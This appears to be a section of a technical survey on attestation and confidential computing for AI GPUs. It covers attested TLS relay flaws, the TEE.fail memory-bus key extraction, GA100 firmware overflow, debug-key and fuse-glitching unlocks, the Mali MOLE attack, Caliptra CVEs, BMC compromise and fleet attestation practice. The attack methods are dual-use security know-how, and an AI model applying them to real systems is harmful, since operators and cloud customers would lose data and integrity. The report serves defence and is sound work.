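The customer accepts the connection only if the other end proves that it holds the private half of *pk*, so the altered server can forward the report but cannot complete the connection. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches. A report that covers only *N* does not give this protection.

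Binding the report to a key does not show whose server holds the key. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the customer to another machine that runs the same approved software but whose memory the attacker may be able to read. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that the combined TLS and attestation protocols they analysed did not verify the server's identity, so one compromised machine anywhere could endanger every customer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof that the machine belongs to an organisation the customer trusts to prevent physical attacks.

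### The 2026 protocol flaw

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that seven methods of tying attestation evidence to a connection had all failed. The affected protocol is attested TLS, which is a different protocol from SPDM. The flaw is in versions that send the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

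The report is based on *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), who used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. If the evidence covers only a nonce, an attacker can relay the evidence. If it covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which is possible if someone outside the protected machine can access it or a software bug has leaked it.

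An attacker with that key can obtain evidence from the genuine server and complete a separate handshake with the customer. The customer sees the right nonce and public key, but shares the connection's encryption keys with the attacker.

TLS 1.3 derives its secrets in stages. The keys that protect the customer's data depend on messages late in the server's side of the handshake, so evidence sent earlier cannot cover those keys. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the evidence after the handshake and including in it a secret that only the two ends of the finished connection can calculate. A relay has one connection to the customer and another to the genuine server, each with a different secret, so the genuine server's evidence would not match the customer's connection.

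Not every user of attested TLS is equally exposed, because a private key that never leaves a well-protected virtual machine is much harder to steal. However, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) notes that bad random numbers can also make a key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

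CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* rates the severity of the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, at 7.5 out of 10. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues reported that another developer, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake, while Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service remained vulnerable. They consider attested TLS one of the weakest parts of confidential computing, partly because its flaws have higher severity scores than physical attacks. That comparison is shaky because the most damaging physical attacks may have no score if vendors consider them outside their security promises.

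### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, is one such attack. It recovers the key that certifies a processor's attestation reports, so the attacker can forge a report instead of relaying one.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a server's processor and one of its DDR5 memory modules and lets an attacker record the traffic. The setup cost less than $1,000 and used second-hand parts, an outdated logic analyser, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

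The interposer could observe only one memory channel, so the researchers changed the server's operating system to place the target data on that channel. They then forced the processor to read the data from memory instead of its internal cache, and controlled the protected program's execution closely enough to know when to record.

The memory was encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. Intel's signing program creates a fresh secret number *k* for each signature and looks up precomputed values according to the bits of *k*. By matching the ciphertexts of these lookups, the researchers recovered *k*. The elliptic-curve signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and anyone with *k* and the hash *h* of the signed message can calculate the private key *d*:

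d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

The researchers needed only one signing operation to obtain the provisioning certification key (PCK) from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They used the PCK to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign arbitrary TDX reports on any processor, without TDX protection.

Chuang and colleagues defeated the GPU checks without an NVIDIA key. aggregoctt's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes that NVIDIA's reports do not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The researchers therefore took a valid GPU report from one computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged processor report. Two applications built on a deployment tool called dstack then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any protection.

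Putting the GPU report inside the TDX quote would not have stopped the attackers, because they could sign any quote. Identifying the virtual machine in the GPU's report would make it harder to borrow a report, but an attacker with a forged quote could still attach a genuine GPU and read the customer's data before the driver encrypts it. GPU evidence therefore depends on the security of the host's signing key as well as the GPU's own.

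Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as vulnerable to the method, and places physical interposer attacks outside Intel's threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, so customers have to make it less likely that an attacker gets physical access to the server. They can require proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list of known machines.

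Such proof matters most on networks that accept any server with valid attestation, because an attacker can join with hardware at home. At a large cloud provider, an attacker would usually need an insider. But attacks that rely on physical access are getting cheaper. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a 2026 interposer costing under $200 that drops memory writes, so that the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to take full control of virtual machines and forge attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

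### After the report

A correct report can become outdated within seconds of the check. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that had this effect on AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access. A malicious operator alters the server's start-up firmware so that it leaves part of the processor's memory-routing system unlocked. The operator can then stop the processor from setting up the table that controls access to protected memory, even though the processor reports that the setup succeeded.

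After the virtual machine passes attestation, the operator can turn on a debug mode and decrypt its memory without the virtual machine detecting it. The attack can also forge attestation reports, so asking for a second report would not reliably reveal it. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, although the researchers demonstrated the attack only on Zen 5.

Repeated attestation can still catch simpler changes, such as a GPU restarting with older firmware. At 1.16 seconds per check, hourly attestation would take about 0.03% of the server's time even if all other work stopped during the check, and a check every minute would take about 1.9%. More frequent checks don't help against an attack on running firmware if the GPU measures its firmware only at boot.

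Session keys can protect against some changes made between attestation checks. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 can delete its session keys and wipe its protected memory before a reset makes that memory visible to the host. An operator who resets the GPU to install other firmware would therefore end the customer's session, and the customer's software should require a new attestation before sending anything else.

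Control-flow attestation checks what a program does after loading. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to programs that use both the main processor and a GPU. Before deployment, the system maps the permitted jumps between blocks of code. During execution, it records the path taken and sends the record to a verifier, which raises an alarm if the program makes a jump not on the map.

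Recording every GPU thread would produce too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp execute the same instructions. WarpGuard records one 16-byte entry per warp at each step, which cuts the data by up to 32 times. When threads in a warp take different paths, it records each path separately.

WarpGuard also records which GPU program the main processor launched and with what settings. Suppose a robot has one approved model for detecting obstacles and another for indoor navigation. If an attacker launches one in place of the other, every file's hash stays the same and the GPU follows a valid path through the wrong program. WarpGuard detects the swap because its policy lists the programs allowed at each launch point. It also covers altered GPU programs, altered launch settings, and hijacked execution on either processor.

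Lindenmeier and colleagues tested a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other embedded devices. They describe the overhead as moderate across standard benchmarks and eight AI inference workloads. Their design assumes that the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy, so it is aimed at attackers who exploit the application but would not protect a cloud customer from the operator. It also does not cover attacks that inject new code into GPU memory. The trace stays in GPU memory until the system sends a batch to the main processor, so an attacker has a short time to tamper with it.

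Topology certificates need less hardware support but prove less. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) use an ordinary GPU program to measure how long each of the chip's processing units takes to read different parts of memory. Small differences in these timings form a fingerprint. A full snapshot takes about 2.5 seconds and requires no administrator rights or key from NVIDIA, so tenants can use the method on GPUs that do not support confidential computing.

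On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, each unit's timing typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The method also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but the two have different numbers of processing units. A customer worried about substitution in a fleet of H100s would need to distinguish chips of the same model, which this experiment did not test. The evidence for identifying the type of GPU is stronger. A B200 contains two dies, and the measurements showed 74 units on each side and a delay of about 30 cycles for reads across the boundary.

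Alpay and Alpay also estimate the server's location from network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the server is at most 79 km from the computer that sent the message. Measurements from 168 computers placed one B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations.

A topology certificate does not show which firmware the GPU is running or whether the operator can read its memory. No device key signs the timings. The verifier checks their hashes and recalculates the result, so a provider might submit old timings recorded from the right GPU instead of new ones. Tenants can reduce this risk by running the timing program themselves, but they cannot eliminate it on a machine the provider controls.

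## Attacks on accelerator firmware

Attestation relies on a GPU's security processors running only the code their maker intended. In 2026 three researchers showed that this condition does not hold on the GA100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip from the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper. Two attacked the chip with software, and the third soldered a small circuit to the card.

All three worked on the CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA launched in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It uses the same silicon as the A100, a much more expensive AI accelerator, but NVIDIA restricted it heavily. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it reaches 0.39 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), about 2% of an A100's speed. Software can use only 8 or 10 GB of its memory, although the package contains far more. The card became nearly useless when Ethereum stopped relying on mining.

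eFuses on the chip record many of these limits, and signed firmware reads the fuses and enforces the limits. A researcher who wants to remove a limit can therefore attack the firmware or the fuses.

### June: an overflow in signed code

*A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, by Jon Pry of Arizona State University, describes an attack on the firmware of Falcon, the small processor design that NVIDIA uses for SEC2 and other control processors. Falcon has a "heavy secure" mode, reserved for code that NVIDIA has signed, which can change settings that the host cannot. hexkyz and SciresM (2021) described an earlier attack, begun in 2018, that defeated the version of Falcon in the Nintendo Switch games console.

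King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) attributes the flaw to a buffer overflow. A signed program copies signature data from the host into a fixed-size buffer without limiting its length, so overlong data overwrites the memory after it, including the address the program will jump to when it finishes a task. Compilers guard against this with a "canary", a value placed in front of that address and compared with a reference copy before the jump. On Falcon the reference copy was in the same writable memory, so one overflow could set both values to the same number and pass the check.

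The faulty code was part of a routine for checking signatures. Automated tools that look for copying instructions can easily miss a flaw like this because the copy uses direct memory access, in which the program writes a few registers and hardware then moves the data. Pry recommends that customers who share GPUs ask vendors for a security analysis that covers direct memory access.

The attack needs control of the host, but not a signing key, a debug connection or any change to the card. Pry used it to lift the limits on arithmetic, memory and the PCIe connection. The new settings survived a GPU reset and a driver reinstallation, so a cloud provider that only resets a GPU between customers would leave them in place. Pry found no way to enable the third generation of PCIe or error-correcting memory, but did not claim that either was impossible.

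Reports of the speed-up disagree. King of Computer Media says that 32-bit arithmetic rose from 0.39 to 94 TFLOPS, and also that it became 31 times faster, which would give only about 12. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The card has 70 active processing units, compared with 108 on an A100 that reaches 19.5 TFLOPS, so full speed should be

19.5 × 70 / 108 ≈ 12.6 TFLOPS

A user who rented eight unlocked cards in July measured exactly 12.6, according to the NVIDIA forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. The user also found that 8-bit integer arithmetic was still restricted, running 3.7 times slower than 16-bit arithmetic, whereas on an A100 it runs twice as fast.

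Others soon used the paper to build a public tool, CMP Unlocker. Tom's Hardware reported that it raised the 8 GB card to 64 GB and the 10 GB card to 40 GB, though stability varied between cards. NVIDIA made these cards from chips that had failed the A100's quality tests, so some of the hidden memory may be defective. The card's second-hand price rose from about $250 to more than $1,000.

Coverage of the paper includes no response from NVIDIA. A corrected program would not fix the vulnerability on cards already sold, because an owner could still load the old signed program from the host unless an anti-rollback counter blocked it.

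Attestation by firmware hash would not have revealed the attack. The loaded program was NVIDIA's own, so its hash would match the reference value, and the overflow changed only what the program did afterwards. The GA100 also predates the signed GPU reports that NVIDIA introduced with Hopper. A report that included the resulting settings might show the change, unless the attacker had also taken over the processor that compiles or signs the report. A customer who rented a supposed A100 could more easily count its processing units, as the topology certificates described earlier do, and find 70 instead of 108.

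### September: a guessed debug key

Petri Krohn presented a second route to the same result at a hacker conference in Darmstadt on 13 September. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) reports unlocking 200 TFLOPS and all 64 GB of the card's usable memory. The 200 TFLOPS figure is for 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and is close to the theoretical maximum for 70 units. The user on NVIDIA's forum measured 162.7 TFLOPS in a matrix test.

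To find the source of the limits, Krohn's group first flashed several versions of the mining card's VBIOS onto an engineering sample of the A100. They concluded that the VBIOS, rather than permanent defects or fuses, imposed the limits on compute and memory. This seems to contradict accounts that blame the fuses, but the chip may well use both. Software alone never raised the number of active units above 70, which suggests that fuses control that limit.

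NVIDIA ships two copies of each piece of this firmware. It encrypts and signs the production copy with production keys and the test copy with separate debug keys. NVIDIA encrypted the test copy with a weak mode of AES that always turns identical 16-byte blocks of plaintext into identical blocks of ciphertext. The zeros padding the end of each section therefore produced a repeating pattern, and the researchers could test guessed keys against this known plaintext. The debug encryption key was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant.

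The guessed key let the attackers read the test copy and find an overflow in it, apparently the one that Pry had described. The key did not let them sign anything, so they used return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already on the chip without loading an unsigned program. The attack seems to need the same access as Pry's, since the host supplies the vulnerable module.

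The damage here came from using a test key to encrypt code that was nearly the same as the production version, whereas the earlier discussion of test keys concerned devices that wrongly accept them. Encryption had also kept independent reviewers from reading that code, and it is hard to know whether it delayed attackers more than it did the people who might have reported the flaw.

NVIDIA is not known to have responded publicly to the talk. As with Pry's attack, attestation would not have detected this one, because the loaded code was genuine. It also cannot detect that someone has decrypted a firmware file on their own computer.

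### November: writing locked fuses

A researcher known as Kate attacked the fuses in Nvidia's GA100 chip with voltage fault injection, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error that the attacker can exploit. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* notes that others had used the same class of attack to bypass AMD's secure processor and switch on paid features in Tesla cars. Kate's circuit disturbed the GA100 during start-up and left its fuse controller in a state that allowed writes. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the board, which used an $8 microcontroller.

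The more serious fault is in how the chip interprets its fuses. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so designers can make a limit permanent by ensuring that burning more fuses only adds restrictions. Kate found that an owner of a GA100 can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses". A chip maker might want that ability to correct a wrong setting at the factory, but it leaves the lock on the fuse controller as the only protection. Anti-rollback counters depend on the same rule, because an attacker who could lower a counter by burning another fuse could defeat it.

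Kate tested ten cards, nine with 80 GB of usable memory and one with 64 GB. Each had between 120 and 126 working processing units, more than the A100, which NVIDIA sells with only 108 of the chip's 128 units enabled. She left units disabled if the factory had marked them as defective.

| | CMP 170HX as sold | After software unlock | After burning fuses | A100 as sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing units | 70 | 70 | 120 to 126 | 108 |
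| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 64 or 80 GB | 40 or 80 GB |
| 32-bit speed, TFLOPS | 0.39 | 12.6 | Not reported | 19.5 |
| 16-bit speed without tensor cores, TFLOPS | About 50 | About 50 | 85.9 | 72.5 |
| PCIe generation | 1 | 2 | 4, after further hardware changes | 4 |

The 85.9 TFLOPS figure comes from a single benchmark that does not use the tensor cores, which perform most AI computation, so it is weak evidence that the modified card is faster than an A100. TechRadar says that Kate lists error-correcting memory, the video engines and the partitioning of one GPU among several users as untested, and that NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, does not yet fully work. Tom's Hardware describes the best card as having the full feature set, but Kate is the better authority on her own cards, so the comparison with a working A100 in a server remains unproven.

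The attack requires physical access, soldering, and between one and 48 hours per card, and a mistake can be permanent. This is a serious obstacle for a remote attacker, but the attack may seem worthwhile to an owner who paid $2,500 for a card and hopes to get something close to a $20,000 one.

Kate reported the flaw to NVIDIA's security team, then published it after another researcher had found it too. NVIDIA has not commented publicly, and it can do little for cards already sold because the fault is in the silicon.

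This card, too, produces no signed report to check. On a GPU that does sign reports, all the firmware could be genuine and unmodified, so only a measurement covering the relevant fuses would differ from NVIDIA's reference value. A verifier would also need to know what the fuses of that particular model should contain, and that they had changed since the GPU left the factory.

### October: consumer cards

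In October, developers used the same kind of firmware flaw to speed up gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* explains that NVIDIA makes these cards perform certain matrix arithmetic at half speed, a limit it does not apply to its Turing and Ampere professional cards. The limit is set in two registers that the host's driver cannot write. By exploiting an overflow in the signed "booter" program on SEC2, the developers were able to give the host write access to those registers. Tom's Hardware traces the bug to Pry's paper.

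This attack also runs in software, on a machine whose owner controls the operating system. It doubled the peak tensor rate of an RTX 4090, from 165.6 to 331.6 TFLOPS, but real programs gained less. One RTX 4090 owner measured 12% to 34% faster 16-bit matrix multiplication. On RTX 30 cards, language models processed their prompts 14% to 36% faster but generated text at about the same speed, because generation depends mostly on how fast the GPU reads its memory.

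The three main projects cover different GPU generations, and many models remain untested. One RTX 3080 Ti with 20 GB stayed at half speed. The developers of two RTX 2080 Ti unlocks warn that their software may damage the hardware. The article includes no response from NVIDIA.

Attestation matters little for a gaming card in its owner's computer, because no remote party is asking for evidence. If someone rented out such cards, a customer would probably notice only that they ran faster than expected.

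### Newer data-centre chips

None of this work shows that the same attacks succeed on Hopper or Blackwell. The developer of the unlock for RTX 30 cards called both "out of scope for this approach". The overflow was in the booter program that starts the GSP on Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs, whereas Hopper normally starts it through the FSP.

That is a reason to expect this exploit to fail, but it is little evidence that the FSP's own code is secure. Nobody outside NVIDIA has published a full review of that code. Hopper also still contains SEC2. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as checking and starting the GSP's firmware, but Gu and colleagues think this work probably moved to the FSP as the design evolved. It is unknown whether Hopper's SEC2 firmware has a flaw like Pry's.

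According to King of Computer Media, Pry's paper warns that confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell depends on the same kind of privileged firmware. Confidential computing treats the operator, who controls the host, as a possible attacker, so any message the firmware accepts from the host could be used in an attack. Gu and colleagues report that with confidential computing on, the GPU sets up its SPDM session before the GSP's main firmware starts. Encrypted messages keep the operator from reading or altering later commands but do not protect a program that mishandles data the operator legitimately supplies, such as a firmware image and its signature.

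An overflow of this kind on an H100 could be worse than on a mining card. If the attacker gained control of the processor that signs measurements, the GPU could send approved hashes to a verifier while running different firmware. The DICE-like derivation of the attestation key would not prevent this, because the compromised program would be the approved one and would hold the correct key. No published work has demonstrated such an attack. TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's checks by using a report from a genuine GPU, without breaking into the GPU's firmware.

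The voltage attack is also unproven on newer chips. Kate did not open the chip's package, so her method is much simpler than the package-opening attacks that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model. The FSP's boot ROM may include defences against power disturbances, and Hopper's fuses may follow safer rules, but outsiders would have to test both. A buyer of H100s can reasonably conclude that an attacker needs a new flaw, but not that no such flaw exists.

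Physical faults can also affect a GPU without changing its firmware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. TechRadar reports that academic teams have done this on NVIDIA GPUs and, more recently, defeated the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as protection. Firmware measurements would not reveal a model weight changed in this way.

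### Flaws in an open root of trust

Caliptra, the open root of trust described earlier, is easier for outsiders to examine because its code is public. Outside auditors had already reviewed its firmware when *Mjolnir* (November 2026) used AI agents to search for vulnerabilities in open projects of this kind and reproduce them. Its results include five vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue.

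One of the five, CVE-2026-11835, lets an attacker bypass secure boot during an update. Caliptra could check a firmware image in memory outside its protected area, where another part of the chip could change the image before Caliptra used it. Hopper GPUs avoid this time-of-check to time-of-use flaw by copying firmware before verifying it. *Mjolnir* rates CVE-2026-11835 as medium severity. Another of the five, CVE-2026-7328, comes from missing permission checks that could let less privileged software crash Caliptra or make it read and write memory it should not reach.

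A third finding was that some of Caliptra's measurements, including those in the certificate for its first firmware, left out the operating mode. A verifier relying on those measurements alone might not be able to tell a chip in subsystem mode from one in the weaker passive mode, where Caliptra signs whatever hash it receives.

A verifier might also miss the secure boot bypass. If Caliptra hashes the approved image and the chip then runs a substitute, the attestation report still contains the approved hash. The table of findings gives a fix number for each of these three findings, but part of the affected code is in the boot ROM, so a chip already manufactured with a faulty ROM would keep that part of the flaw.

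The findings partly support publishing firmware. Reviewers could identify the faulty lines, and developers could repair them before more companies copied the design into their chips. But attackers can run similar agents on the same code and on decrypted copies of proprietary firmware, which Krohn's work shows can become available.

### Mali: firmware loaded by an untrusted kernel

Unlike the NVIDIA attacks, the MOLE attack on Arm's Mali GPUs did not have to get around a signature check, because there was none. Mali GPUs are common in phones, and recent ones contain a microcontroller that schedules their work. The operating system's kernel loads the microcontroller's firmware.

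Researchers have designed protected environments for Arm devices that let an application use the GPU while hiding its data from the kernel. A small trusted program controls which memory the kernel and GPU can reach. The designers overlooked the GPU's microcontroller, and the MOLE attack exploits this. An attacker who controls the kernel loads altered firmware onto the microcontroller. From inside the GPU, that firmware can read protected data at more than 40 MB per second or tamper with a neural network's results.

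FAARM, a proposed defence, has the processor's most privileged software check the firmware before the GPU uses it. The kernel passes the image to this software, called the secure monitor, which then does three things:

1. It verifies the vendor's signature with a public key stored on the device.
2. It compares the version number, so that the kernel cannot load an old vulnerable release.
3. It locks the memory that holds the firmware, so that the kernel cannot change the image after the check.

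In the evaluation, FAARM rejected altered images and blocked attempts to overwrite approved ones. Each verification took about 1.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a check at start-up. But the test was emulated in Google Colab, an online programming service, rather than run on a real GPU. The results support the logic of the check but provide little evidence about whether the memory lock would hold on Mali hardware or how long the check would take on a phone's processor. Device makers would also have to add the check to their secure monitors, and the vendor would have to sign the firmware.

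Attestation of the processor and its trusted software would not have detected MOLE, because neither had changed. To reveal the attack, the device would have had to hash the microcontroller's firmware and include the result in its report. FAARM checks the firmware in the secure monitor, which is also a good place to measure it, since the monitor already has the image and the kernel can't alter it afterwards.

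### Compromise elsewhere in the server

An attacker may not need the GPU to change what a model does. In October 2026 Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated a compromise of AI infrastructure that affected a model. Eclypsium sells products for finding compromised firmware, so it gains if customers see such attacks as urgent. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often attackers use it.

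An attack on a server's baseboard management controller could also compromise the model. An intruder could get in through a login flaw like the one Eclypsium found in AMI's software, then use the controller to restart the server from an operating system image that the intruder supplies. From there the intruder could read the server's disks, unless they are encrypted, and replace the file of model weights. The GPU would then run the altered model on genuine, fully updated firmware.

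The controller may also allow a remote version of the kind of attack that Kate carried out with a soldering iron. On some Supermicro boards, researchers used BMC vulnerabilities to reach the bus that controls the main processor's voltage regulator. They caused errors inside Intel's SGX enclaves by lowering the voltage, and could permanently disable the server by raising it. This work targeted server processors, so it does not show that a BMC can control a GPU's voltage precisely enough to bypass the GPU's checks.

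The intruder can also use the controller to send firmware updates to the GPU. The GPU should reject a forged VBIOS, but it may accept an old one with a valid signature.

| What the intruder does through the BMC | What the GPU's report shows | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs an old, signed VBIOS | The old version, which passes if its reference file is still valid | A minimum version in the customer's policy |
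| Starts a different operating system | Nothing unusual | The server's boot measurements |
| Replaces the model's weights on disk | Nothing unusual | A hash of the weights, checked before loading |
| Rewrites the BMC's own firmware | Nothing unusual | A measurement signed by a separate root of trust |
| Logs in to the BMC with a stolen password | Nothing unusual | Login records kept outside the server |

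Some servers already include the external root of trust needed for the fourth row, but it would miss an intruder who exploits the BMC's running firmware without changing the stored copy. The evidence also needs a route to the verifier that bypasses the BMC, because a compromised BMC could block the reports even though it couldn't forge them. A verifier should therefore treat a missing report as a failed check.

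## Running updates and attestation across a large fleet

An operator with thousands of servers has to decide how quickly to install each firmware release, which versions its verifier should accept, and what to do when a healthy GPU fails attestation.

### The cost of updating and the cost of waiting

Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, and an update takes each GPU offline for 20 minutes. The update costs

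10,000 × 20/60 ≈ 3,333 GPU-hours

That is about 0.05% of the fleet's monthly capacity, but the actual loss is often higher because a training job spread over many servers usually stops when one of them restarts.

A faulty release can waste far more GPU time than the update itself. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that release 1.6.0 of the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper boards might make a GPU drop off the PCIe bus at start-up in Protected PCIe mode, which extends confidential computing to the whole board. Release 1.7.0 avoids the fault. If a fault like this disabled all 10,000 GPUs for a day, the operator would lose 240,000 GPU-hours, 72 times what the update takes. Operators can't always roll back to an earlier release. NVIDIA doesn't support returning these boards from release 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier when they run confidential computing.

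Driver updates carry the same risk. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, reports that installing driver 565 instead of the 550 series in NVIDIA's guide crashed the virtual machine's kernel.

Delaying an update leaves known flaws open. For example, vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, lists a VBIOS flaw in the eight-GPU Hopper boards that could let someone with only a tenant's access put a GPU into a "bad state". Until the operator installs the fix, any customer who rents one of those GPUs can try to exploit the flaw.

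### Staged rollout

Most large operators update a few machines first, watch them, and then move on to larger groups. Here the operator updates four groups at three-day intervals.

| Group | GPUs | Updated on | GPUs reached so far | Time left unpatched, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Day 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 920 | Day 3 | 1,000 | 2,760 |
| 3 | 3,000 | Day 6 | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | Day 9 | 10,000 | 54,000 |

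A release that disables every GPU it reaches would disable 80 GPUs instead of 10,000, but the average GPU would keep the old flaw for about 7.5 days.

Small groups are poor at finding rare faults. If a release breaks one GPU in 500, the chance of seeing at least one failure among the first 80 is

1 − (499/500)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.15

and it reaches 86% only after the second group, when 1,000 GPUs have the new firmware. The mix of machines matters as much as the number. If no server in the first group had used Protected PCIe mode, the operator would have missed the fault in release 1.6.0.

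When attackers are already using a flaw, the operator can shorten the interval to 12 hours. This cuts the exposure to a sixth, but 12 hours is too short to reveal a fault that takes two days to appear. The operator can also update servers rented to outside customers before those running its own jobs.

### Keeping reference values in step

NVIDIA generates new reference values with each build of the driver and the VBIOS. A verifier needs access to them before the first GPU restarts on the new firmware, or it will reject a correctly updated machine.

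On day 4 of the rollout above, 1,000 GPUs run the new version and 9,000 run the old one. The verifier has to accept both, because dropping the old version would mean rejecting 9,000 healthy GPUs. Unless an anti-rollback counter prevents it, someone with administrator access could then reinstall the old version on an updated GPU, and the GPU would still pass. If the verifier keeps accepting the old version after day 9, the patch offers no protection against that attacker.

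An operator can avoid both errors by recording when it updated each server and requiring the new version only from those servers. A cloud customer has no such record, but it could ask the provider for a completion date and refuse the old version after that.

NVIDIA can retire a driver or VBIOS version for everyone by revoking the certificate on that version's reference file. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. If a certificate is on hold, the verifier gives a warning, so operators know they may need to switch.

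Certificates also expire. In Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the certificates on the VBIOS and driver reference files expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificate expires in 9999. Such a machine will eventually fail attestation even if nothing on it changes.

NVIDIA sometimes has no reference file for a firmware version. In the NVIDIA forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed out that NVIDIA's service had no file for one H200 VBIOS version but had one for a newer version. Owners running the older version could not attest their GPUs, even though the GPUs were genuine. An operator should therefore check that the file exists before installing a release.

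### Mismatches on healthy GPUs

Some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after NVIDIA's diagnostics repair them. If a memory channel is faulty, the diagnostics can permanently disable it by burning fuses, so the owner doesn't have to return the card. The burned fuses change the GPU's measurements, and drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, including 550.90.07, which the earlier attestation example uses.

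NVIDIA describes these failures as "not a security vulnerability" and suggests that operators show its advisory to their security teams. But operators can't tell from the advisory why a particular GPU failed. Kate unlocked her mining cards by burning fuses too, and if someone found a way to do that on a Hopper GPU, it might cause the same kind of mismatch. Upgrading the driver and attesting again is a better test, because a mismatch that remains after the upgrade needs another explanation.

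Google Cloud documents another false alarm, in which attestation fails at measurement record 9. Stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again clears the fault, but rebooting from inside it does not. lripoll96 posted logs from an H100 server on Google Cloud in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*. The server failed attestation after a reboot on 19 February 2026, passed after a fresh start on 1 March, and failed again after an automatic reboot on 2 March. Both failures produced the same wrong hash, and the signature, certificate, nonce and version checks all passed.

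The repeated hash makes random corruption unlikely, but altered firmware would also give the same hash every time. lripoll96 asked what record 9 covers, since the output labels it only "Firmware". Fully stopping and starting the virtual machine may move it to a different GPU, so passing attestation afterwards is weak evidence about the GPU that failed.

### Learning to ignore alarms

Suppose one healthy GPU in 1,000 fails its attestation check each day. A fleet of 10,000 then produces ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. If an attacker also compromises one GPU that year, only about one alarm in 3,650 will be real. Staff who have cleared thousands of alarms by restarting machines will probably clear the real one the same way.

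NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who see a mismatch to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device only if the mismatch persists. This is reasonable advice for a malfunction, but after an attack the reset could remove altered firmware from the GPU's memory along with the evidence of what it did. The operator should save the report, with the record number and both hashes, before resetting the device.

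Exceptions should also be narrow. An operator with the record 9 fault might configure its verifier to ignore record 9, but then any firmware measured there would pass. Accepting only the known wrong hash, and only for the affected driver and VBIOS versions, is much safer because other altered firmware would produce a different hash. The exception should end when NVIDIA and Google release a fix, since nobody outside those companies seems to know what the wrong hash represents.

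A failed check also has to stop the work. With confidential computing on, the GPU accepts jobs only in its "ready" state. NVIDIA's software leaves the user or the operator's control software to set that state after a successful check, so an administrator in a hurry can set it by hand after a failed one. Errors in the tools can have a similar effect. In NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0*, an update to its attestation toolkit, the function that gathers evidence returns an empty list if nobody has set up a verifier, and logs "Unknown verifier - Assuming all is good".

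### Trust anchors that outsiders cannot check

A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the reference value it is compared with. CENSUS tried to check these values independently on early-access Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with H100s.

| Component | What CENSUS could establish |
|---|---|
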